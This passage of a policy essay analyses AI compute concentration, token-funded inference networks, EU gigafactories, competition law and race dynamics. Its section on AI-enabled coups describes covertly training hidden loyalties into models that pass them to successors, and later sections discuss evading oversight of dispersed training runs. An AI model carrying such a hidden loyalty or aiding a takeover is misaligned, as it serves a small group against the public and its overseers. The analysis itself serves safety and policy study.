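Gonka could contribute more by making it harder to cut customers off. Liberman and Liberman complain that providers withdraw popular models, change terms overnight and deny service because of sanctions. A month after their essay, the US government's order took Fable 5 away from every customer. A government can give such an order to one company far more easily than to thousands of independent machine owners in different countries. But the brothers give no figures for Gonka's customer numbers or revenue, so their essay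 is an argument for such networks rather than evidence that this one works.

### Customers or new tokens?

A token network can have low prices and heavy use while investors cover much of the cost. Suppose a miner spends $1.00 to run a model, charges the customer $0.60 and receives new tokens worth $0.50. The miner makes a profit of $0.10, and the customer pays 40 per cent less than the model costs to run. If the token's price falls by more than 20 per cent, the miner starts losing money and has to raise prices or leave. In April, Bittensor's token, TAO, fell by most of that 20 per cent in two hours.

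In October 2026 Bittensor was issuing 3,600 TAO a day, worth $900,000 at the price of about $250 that CoinGape reported, or roughly $330 million a year. The subnets that sell computing power were bringing in about $20 million a year in 2025, according to TAO Times' *Jason Calacanis Backed Bittensor Fund*. That is 6 per cent of the value of the new tokens. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different years and the revenue figure excludes other kinds of subnet, but customer revenue would have to be many times higher to replace the new tokens. Chutes, a subnet that runs models, received 9.3 per cent of the new tokens earlier in 2026, which would be worth about $30 million a year at October's price.

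Existing TAO holders bear the cost of new tokens. A year's issue adds about 1.3 million TAO to the roughly 11.2 million in existence in July 2026, so a holder who received none of it would see their share of the supply shrink by about a tenth. Holders may accept this because, like investors in a loss-making start-up, they hope customers will eventually pay. Since July, subnets whose tokens attract too little demand have lost most or all of their new TAO. However, demand for a token depends on what investors expect as well as what customers buy, so a subnet whose token is in demand can still have few customers.

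The next halving will cut the subsidy in half unless the price of TAO doubles. Even at October's price, a year of the subsidy would have paid for only about a week of Anthropic's compute in early 2026.

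## Public computing centres and competition law

Governments can help developers who lack chips by providing computing capacity, or by using competition law to stop the owners of large machines from shutting them out. Both have become harder because companies now own most of the largest machines.

### How public supercomputers fell behind

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, which the US government ran for scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) traced this shift using data on about 500 systems. Each system was on a single campus and had at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance when it opened.

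The performance of the leading private systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and that of the leading public ones by 1.9, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years. In March 2025 the largest public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22 per cent of the performance of the leading private system, Colossus. If both trends continued, that share would fall to about 12 per cent by the end of 2026. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with $600 million for El Capitan.

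Companies' share of total computing performance rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 to 15 per cent. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and companies' true share may be higher because they publish less about their machines than governments do.

Universities can rent chips from companies, but Pilz and colleagues say that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, is often too expensive for them. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, 4,000 H100s would cost $4.3 million to $8.6 million for 30 days. Marciniak argues that researchers without industrial amounts of compute can study small models and efficient methods but may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems. Free cloud credits help, but they can steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider's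 platform.

The amount of compute a researcher needs depends on the claim they want to test. Studying how an open-weight model behaves requires only enough chips to run it, about 35 H100s for Kimi K3. Checking whether a training method works at full scale may require another training run, which would cost millions of dollars for a model like DeepSeek's R1.

### Europe's planned gigafactories

The European Union's main answer is a plan for seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for companies, researchers and public bodies. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, is running the competition to build them. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set these terms for each site:

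| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU money, both phases | €500 million | €1 billion |

Europe's most powerful public AI machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A medium site would therefore start at about JUPITER's size and later triple.

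The EU will not own the gigafactories. Consortia will pay for the buildings, chips and running costs, an estimated €4 billion to €5 billion per site. The EU and national governments will promise to buy part of the computing time for five years, with payments starting when a site opens. The EU's contribution cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match it.

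According to EuroHPC JU, each government decides who gets the computing time it buys. At first, 40 to 50 per cent of the publicly bought time will go to ready-made services, such as access to models already running on the site. These suit public offices and small companies without AI specialists. The rest is for people who build, train or adapt models. If a government needs a large block of chips at once to train a big model, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it.

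Hyperscalers can also rent space in the gigafactories, and the EU's rules on data and control may not apply to the services they run there. Bidders may start with a few large customers if they have a plan to admit more of Europe's AI developers later. These terms make the sites easier to finance, but some of the new capacity could go to the companies that Europe wants to depend on less.

### Cost, scale and delays

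The EU expects the seven sites to attract more than €30 billion ($36 billion at $1.20 to the euro), including over €20 billion from private investors. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. At that rate they spend $36 billion in about 18 days, though some of that money is not for AI. Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, plans to invest another $92.5 billion in its financial year ending May 2027, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (AktienCheck, 2026).

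The seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents at full size, about a third of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Their first phase requires 220,000, or about 1 per cent of the world's stock at that time. But the first sites may not open until the second half of 2028. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year, it will reach about 200 million by mid-2028, and 220,000 would be only 0.1 per cent of it. Consortia can build more than the minimum, but they get no extra EU money if they do.

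EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* lists 76 proposals from 2025 for AI gigafactories at 60 sites. The formal competition opened only in July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. In October the EU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

The deadline for medium sites then moved to 4 February 2027. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, called the delay very regrettable but said governments had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that she hoped projects could start within a year. In early November the deadline for large sites was still 3 December, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*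 (2026), but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December.

One reason for bidders to hesitate is that only the first phase has firm funding, about €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from national governments. Up to €4 billion more from the EU depends on its budget from 2028, which governments have not agreed.

Demand is another problem. Unnamed industry experts cited in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* said that very few companies want to rent compute to train their own models. Potential bidders have a reason to push for better terms, but their complaint deserves attention. If European developers mainly lack customers or investors, more chips will not be enough to make them competitive.

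### Research computing in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain have smaller schemes aimed mainly at researchers. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, combining time on government supercomputers with contributions from companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated its initial capacity at about 5,000 H100s. American researchers and teachers apply with a proposed project, and reviewers decide who gets time.

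Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as the H100, and the smaller Dawn machine in Cambridge. Academics and small companies can apply for computing time, and the government also directs some of it to its own priorities. The government plans to expand the resource 20-fold by 2030.

Both schemes can either help many projects a little or a few projects a lot. If 500 projects shared 5,000 chips equally, each would have ten, enough to adapt a small model but too few to run Kimi K3. Giving one project all 5,000 for three months would allow a serious training run, but the other 499 would have to wait.

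### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally allows a company to be large, so Google can lawfully own a quarter of the world's AI compute. Authorities can act against abuse of a dominant position, agreements that restrict competition, and mergers that would reduce competition too much.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report published by US Federal Trade Commission staff in January 2025, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights, and the laboratories had to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. Staff warned that such deals could make it harder for laboratories to switch clouds, limit other developers' access to chips and talent, and give investors confidential information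 about a competitor. They did not conclude that the companies had broken the law.

At least one of these ties loosened without a regulator's order. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute in January 2025, and by the end of the year OpenAI was also using chips owned by Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI needed more compute than one partner could easily provide. A smaller laboratory has less power to renegotiate, so limits on exclusive deals would probably help it more.

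Partnerships can also fall outside merger law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence had not grown into control.

Meta had barred competing general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp. In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it intended to order the company to readmit them while it investigated. Such an order can help a developer reach customers, but the developer still needs chips to train and run its assistant.

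A duty to provide access to models themselves would be harder to impose. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about Google's Android Auto, that a dominant company may have to let a competitor connect to a platform it built for others to use. A model sold to outside developers is somewhat like such a platform. But Cursor would have struggled to use this argument against OpenAI, whose models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor users' traffic. A laboratory could also cite security as a reason to refuse access, and an access duty on Anthropic would not have overridden the US government's order to withdraw Fable 5.

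The table matches possible remedies to the problems they address.

| Problem | Remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory is tied to its investor's cloud | Limits on exclusivity and compulsory spending | Other clouds may have no spare chips |
| Customers cannot easily leave a cloud or model | Interoperability (common technical standards) and low switching fees | Staff and software still have to adapt |
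| A platform or laboratory shuts out a competitor | Duty to give access on fair terms | Authorities usually have to prove dominance, and safety can justify refusal |
| Large buyers reserve scarce memory years ahead | Limits on reservations that shut out competitors | Reservations also pay for new factories |
| Leaders buy struggling competitors | Merger control | The competitor may fail anyway |

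Many competitors could struggle if investment collapses. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares such a collapse with the busts in American railways and warns that dominant companies could absorb their competitors unless regulators act first. The largest companies are under financial pressure too. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. But few start-ups can raise money on the same scale as these companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to sell $85 billion of securities.

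Marciniak argues that competition law is necessary but insufficient, and that public research capacity has to accompany it. The table supports that view, because none of these remedies directly gives a university the chips for a large experiment.

### The same chips and a new gatekeeper

Critics can object that public centres must wait for chips like every other buyer. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the gigafactories get hardware, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will still be American. The letters also do not increase the supply of memory, and Micron has already sold more than 75 per cent of its output for its 2027 financial year,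 according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

Public buying can still help if the aim is to change who gets the chips. The 600,000 H100-equivalents planned for the gigafactories are less than 3 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, so the purchases should barely affect other buyers. But the American government could restrict further supplies to Europe, as it has done to China. The EU encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase but does not require them to.

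Someone also has to decide who may use a public centre. Every gigafactory has to screen its users, including those who rent through a hyperscaler. If giving a foreign organisation access might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests, a public supervisory body has to approve it first. Because access would depend partly on official approval, a researcher whose work embarrassed a government might worry about applying for computing time.

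That risk is smaller when both public centres and commercial clouds are available, because a start-up rejected by one can still apply to the other. Public centres can reduce the risk further by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for refusals and allowing appeals.

### Useful without matching the frontier

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), by Vance-Law and Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, argues that alternatives to the largest AI companies do not need to match the frontier. They interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives and mapped nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found working alternatives at every level except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, which remain concentrated. People who build alternatives are likely to be optimistic about them, but the systems already in use are good evidence that alternatives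 can be built.

The gigafactories could support a lot of useful work by this standard. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speeds, a full-size large site running for 100 days could perform 1.3 to 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 32 to 75 times the training compute of R1, but about a quarter to three fifths of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from 2025. A third of the site's time would be enough to train a model with more than ten times R1's compute. A university could test a safety method with far less, and a public office could run an existing open-weight model without training anything.

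The argument is weaker for developers who compete directly with the leaders. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, a public laboratory with a good but older model could fall further behind each year. It could still check many of the leaders' claims and keep basic services running if a company withdrew its model, but it would struggle to win customers who always want the most capable system.

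## Whether more competitors make the race safer

Supporters of an open race argue that it protects people from tyranny, because nobody can easily dominate others who have equally good AI. Critics argue that developers racing each other will neglect safety and may lose control of what they build. Both can be right, because tyranny and loss of control are different dangers.

Developers train models and may compete to be first, while users only run finished models. A million new users can therefore change who benefits from AI, or who misuses it, without adding a competitor to the race.

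### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could make tyranny easier. Until now, anyone trying to take over a country has needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can ignore orders, and such refusals have stopped coups. AI could remove this protection in four steps:

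1. AI becomes capable enough to replace soldiers, officials and technical staff, so a leader can manage without their consent.
2. Leaders make AI systems loyal to themselves. A head of state could do this openly in the army and civil service. Staff at an AI company could do it secretly, by training a hidden loyalty into a model that others come to rely on.
3. A small group gets exclusive use of the strongest AI for planning, hacking, weapons development or persuasion, while everyone else has weaker systems.
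4. The group uses these advantages to stage a coup, build its own armed force or gradually dismantle the checks on an elected government.

Using AI to do AI research makes the second and third steps more dangerous. A model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the models it helps build, and a laboratory whose lead compounds could get far ahead before outsiders notice.

The argument is a forecast, and its first step requires AI that can run an army or a ministry without human staff, which no developer has demonstrated. The third step has a mild precedent. At first, only Anthropic and its chosen partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at hacking, though nothing suggests that any of them wanted to seize power.

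Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share their strongest models with several independent institutions, but they do not conclude that everyone should have them. They also want developers to check the models for hidden loyalties and train them to refuse to help with a coup. These measures could protect people even if there were only one leading developer.

### When competitors can keep each other in check

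Supporters of an open race reply that a balance of power would prevent a takeover. If several developers had comparable AI and one attempted a takeover, the others could use theirs to detect the attack, defend computer networks and help the authorities resist.

But more developers also means more people who might try. If each of n developers has a small probability q of attempting a takeover, and each attempt succeeds with probability f(n), then:

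probability of a successful takeover ≈ n × q × f(n)

Going from one developer to five reduces the danger only if each attempt becomes less than a fifth as likely to succeed. This is plausible if the five are evenly matched, but much less so if one is far ahead.

Developers are evenly matched only if they have similar numbers of chips as well as similar models, because a developer with more chips can run more copies of its model. Open-weight releases therefore do more to even out access to AI capabilities than to even out power.

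The developers also have to be independent of each other and of any one government. In June 2026 the US government made one American laboratory withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit a release. Several laboratories under the same government may restrain each other, but they offer weak protection against that government.

### How a race can lower safety

The best-known formal model of the opposite danger comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

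score = c − s

The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. The enmity e ranges from 0, where teams do not mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, ability matters much more than cutting safety, because giving up all safety adds only one point to a team's score.

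Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e ÷ µ. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, or ε ÷ n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

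s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose full safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

Teams behave differently if they know more. The table applies the paper's formulas with enmity at 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
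| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Extra teams reduce the risk in only one row of the table, where ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two when µ is above about 3.8.

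When every team's capability is public, the leader lowers its safety just enough to stay ahead of the second-best team. The average capability gap between the top two is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five, so the leader has less room to be careful when there are more teams.

The leading laboratories of 2026 are closest to this last case. They can test each other's released models and see who is close behind, but they can't see what the others are using privately. If so, the model predicts that more serious competitors would make the race more dangerous. But the model is very simple, with one winner and one decision about safety, and it leaves out the harm a winner could do by using a safe AI to dominate everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would lower the risk of an accident but create the kind of concentration that Davidson, Finnveden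 and Hadshar fear.

A laboratory adds to this pressure only if it has some chance of winning, but one that is far behind still has its own reasons to cut corners on safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done. A game is weak evidence of how companies behave, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pressure on them. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. The report found little evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

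States may feel the same pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who cannot accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control.

### Can competitors stop together?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said such a pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model of two companies to examine why.

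Each company's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its competitor's does. Advancing also risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk depends only on the more advanced company. If both stop advancing, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

A company whose competitor has stopped prefers to stop too once the rate at which disaster might arrive exceeds the rate at which advancing would increase its profits. If each company can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past this point, because whichever stops first knows the other will follow.

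If a company takes time to notice that its competitor has stopped, the competitor falls behind in the meantime and is still exposed to the danger. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race until a disaster happens, even though each would prefer that both stopped.

Trust matters too, because a company may suspect that its competitor will never stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, disaster arrives after an average of one year of racing. If a company takes two years on average to notice that the other has stopped, their formulas give three ranges of trust:

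- If each company thinks there is less than about a 9 per cent chance that its competitor is willing to stop, both always race to disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above about 17 per cent, endless racing between two willing companies becomes unlikely, and more so as trust grows.

The percentages are low because the example makes racing extremely dangerous.

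Faster detection does not always help. At a trust level of about 8 per cent, the two companies can agree to stop at once if detection takes more than about 28 months. If it takes between about seven and 28 months, each prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop, so the agreement fails. Stopping first in the hope that the other will follow is worthwhile only if detection takes less than about seven months.

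*Racing to Ruin* covers only two companies, so it does not directly test the effect of more competitors. Its result for immediate detection also holds with more companies, but trust probably becomes harder. If each competitor has an independent 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all are willing falls from 90 per cent with one competitor to 59 per cent with five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

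Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that stopping is even harder for two companies if each can hide its latest capabilities until it releases them. A company that sees a competitor stop can stop too without falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that more information raises the risk, because a leader that learns someone is close behind is tempted to cut corners.

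### More laboratories, or more sharing?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the number of laboratories directly. Laboratories choose how much compute to spend on making AI more capable during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least:

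threshold = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is how much each loses from a month's delay, 0.25 per cent. κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, 7.5 per cent, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, which is half with three laboratories. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates for all. The second grows with N because each laboratory has more competitors to take the prize from.

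| Laboratories | Threshold per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, with one speed rule for all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75 per cent risk for three laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research, so these figures are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more informative than its size. Gan also assumes that every new laboratory brings its own chips, so the result does not show what would happen if more laboratories divided a fixed supply.

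In the same model, Gan shows that if every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. None could get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed. Each would also bear the full danger of its own research, because its findings would advance every laboratory's capabilities.

Real releases are far from this ideal. Developers release weights months after they first use a model and keep many of their methods private. This partial openness can have the opposite effect, because it brings competitors closer together but still leaves a reward for being first.

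A rule on speed would need less openness, but it would have to cover everyone, because one laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

### Openness now and openness later

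In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom explains why openness could be good for years and then become dangerous. In the short run, free software and published methods let more people use AI at little extra cost. In the medium run, companies might invest less if competitors can copy their work. But they could still benefit from investing by profiting from a brief head start, attracting researchers who want to publish, or selling something that becomes more valuable when AI is free, as Nvidia does with chips. Bostrom judges the short- and medium-run effects to be mostly beneficial.

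When very advanced AI is close, a lead gives a developer time for safety work. A developer that is 12 months ahead can spend six months testing its model and still be first. If openness has cut the lead to three months, the same testing puts it three months behind. Bostrom worries that openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities could make the race so tight that no developer could use a safety method that causes delay and still win.

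Openness about safety methods and a developer's goals does not create this problem, and Bostrom considers it probably good in the short and long run. The paper also favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. The case for other kinds of openness depends partly on whose interests count. People alive today have more to gain from AI arriving early, while someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept a longer delay to make it safer.

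### Counting users as well as developers

The number of users matters most for misuse. If each of N users has an independent probability q of using a model to cause serious harm, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is one in a million, this probability is 0.1 per cent for 1,000 users but almost 100 per cent for 10 million. A developer can also lower q by checking who its users are, as Anthropic does for security work, but nobody can vet the people who download a model.

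| Danger | Effect of more developers | Effect of more users |
|---|---|---|
| A small group seizes power | Lowers the risk if they are evenly matched and independent | Lowers it if users can run strong models without the developer's permission |
| Competitors rush and lose control | Usually raises it | Little direct effect, though more customers make winning more valuable |
| Someone misuses a model | Raises it if the newcomers have weaker safeguards | Raises it, but also gives more defenders the same tools |

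Giving more people access to AI models can allow more safety researchers to study them. Konwinski compares AI with medicine and aviation, which became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. This is a good reason to give outside researchers strong models and enough compute to study them. It is a weaker reason to want more companies racing to release products, because researchers can find a model's flaws without trying to build its successor.

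### The open-model dispute of 2026

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir published an open letter in support of open-weight models. They warned the US government against restricting the technology too heavily (Lichtenberg, 2026) and presented open models as essential to American technological leadership (Fortune, 2026). The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, they joined within days, but Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

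The signatories argued that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. This is true, but developers can respond to misuse of a closed model, whereas they cannot recall downloaded weights.

Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. In the reply, which Willison quotes, he warned that people could use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments might build stronger AI than the United States. The first warning is about the number of users, and the second is about which states have leading developers. Amodei also called for action against industrial-scale distillation but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

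In a podcast interview in August, OpenAI's Sam Altman described the opposite fear, that a few companies or people could control AI while everyone else loses their say (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He also takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but thinks fear of it could persuade people to give up too much liberty. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its strongest ones closed, so it is one of the few companies with the kind of control Altman worries about.

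The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published before the letter, argues that governments should put more effort into strengthening defences than into restricting models. It cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to nine months, so restrictions gain little time. It calls for faster patching and better intruder detection. Yet the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

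This case is convincing for hacking, because a software company can repair a flaw and send the fix to everyone. Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can help, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating software. A delay of several months is therefore more useful for biological abilities than for hacking. It may be reasonable to release a model's weights only if tests show that the model adds little to people's ability to carry out a biological attack.

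The start-up Thinking Machines tried this with an open-weight model called Inkling. Clark reports that four outside organisations tested it, and that the company trained versions to comply with harmful requests to see the worst that users could make it do. These versions gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and were comparable to existing open-weight models. This test is much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses. But if each developer compares its model only with those already released, small increases in harmful capability could add up to a dangerous one.

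### Overseeing dispersed training

Governments can supervise large data centres fairly easily. The owners are identifiable and buy chips from a handful of suppliers, and the sites need so much electricity that they are hard to hide. A government can inspect a site, order it to stop, or require its owner to report large training runs.

Dispersed training removes most of these advantages. A run 1,000 times the size of Covenant-72B would need about 17,000 machines, which could be in dozens of countries. Each machine would draw roughly as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. No single contributor would do enough of the work to attract attention, and shutting down some machines would only slow the run.

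Rules based on total training compute would still apply in principle. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, wherever the machines were. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. To apply such rules to a larger network run, the authorities would have to discover it and then decide who was legally responsible.

Organisers are the most promising starting point for regulation, since both Pluralis and Covenant AI kept considerable control over their runs. Regulators could require organisers to report large runs and test models before releasing them. This would be much harder if a network had no identifiable organiser.

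Authorities can also act on the supply of chips. Makers could record who buys large numbers of data-centre chips, which would help authorities notice big contributors. Tracking consumer graphics cards would be far more intrusive and less useful, because millions of people own them for games and other ordinary uses.

Once a model exists, governments can require the companies that host it to watch for serious misuse and cut off the users responsible. This does not work for models small enough to run at home. Criminal law and stronger defences can be used against misuse of any model, wherever it came from.

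For now, developers train the most capable models in large data centres, so supervising those centres covers the developers most likely to reach a dangerous ability first. A company that spreads its training across several of its own sites also remains easy to identify. Networks may later reproduce the same ability, and the delay helps only if governments and companies use it to prepare by repairing software, improving DNA screening and testing the models already available.
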